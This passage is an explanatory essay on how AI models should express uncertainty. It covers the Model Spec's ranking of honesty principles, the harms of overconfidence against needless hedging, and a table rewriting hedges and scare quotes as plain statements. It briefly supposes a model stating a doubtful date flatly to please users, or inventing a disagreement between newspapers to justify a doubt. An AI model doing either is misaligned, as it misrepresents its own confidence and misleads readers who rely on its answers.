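*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the 2025 Spec made "Do not lie" a user-level principle but "Express uncertainty" only a guideline, which ranks lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that a user can override a user-level principle only explicitly, whereas context alone can override a guideline. This ranking gives weak protection against misleading confidence, because a casual request for a punchy answer might be enough to make the model drop a hedge the reader needed.

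Mowshowitz contrasts the new Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. It is easier to check a particular hedge against rules than against a document about character, but the document has wider scope, since no list of rules is likely to cover every use of "perhaps".

### Stating doubtful claims flatly

Complaints about needless caveats could push developers to remove hedges that a model needs. Suppose a model gives 1998 as the year a reform passed in only 11 of 20 conversations, but writes "The reform passed in 1998" because users find hedges irritating. On the usual explanation of Moore's paradox, that sentence presents the model as believing the claim, so it misrepresents the model's state at least as much as a needless "probably" does.

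Unwarranted confidence is also often more harmful than an unnecessary hedge. A reader may lose a few minutes checking a date because of a needless hedge, but may put the wrong date in a contract because of unwarranted confidence. However, if someone smells gas and asks whether to leave the house, answering "It might be a good idea to go outside" could do more harm than any overconfident answer about a reform.

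A developer who trains a model to hedge less should check that it drops hedges mainly from answers it gives every time it is asked the same question. Preference training with reward models that penalise expressions of doubt would tend to remove useful hedges too.

### Plain alternatives

A writer can often replace a distancing marker with the information behind it. Instead of putting a term in scare quotes, they can say who uses it or what is wrong with it, and instead of hedging, they can give the reason for the doubt.

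| With a marker | In plain words |
|---|---|
| The "ceasefire" held overnight. | Both governments call it a ceasefire, but shelling continued in two towns. |
| The so-called safety review is finished. | The company has finished what it calls a safety review. It did not test the brakes. |
| The reform probably passed in 1998. | Two newspapers give 1998 and one gives 1999. I have not found the official record. |
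| You may possibly need to give a month's notice. | The notice period depends on the state you live in. In most states it is a month. |
| I think there may be a mistake in line 12. | Line 12 divides by zero when the list is empty. |

The plain versions give readers something to check. A reader who learns that the newspapers disagree can look up the official record, but one who sees only "probably" just knows to be careful. The plain versions also separate doubt from politeness, because mentioning an error in line 12 gently doesn't make the error any less certain.

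Plain wording takes more space, and a page that explained every small doubt would be tiring to read. "Probably" is enough when the reader doesn't need the reason. If the model has no objection to a word, it can use the word without scare quotes.

A statement that replaces a marker also has to be true. "Critics call it a sham" is no better than scare quotes if no critic has said so. A model that is unsure for no identifiable reason might invent one because the format seems to require one. In that case, "I'm not sure of the year" is better than a made-up disagreement between newspapers. Still, a reader can catch the made-up disagreement by checking the newspapers, whereas a single needless "probably" is almost impossible to catch.
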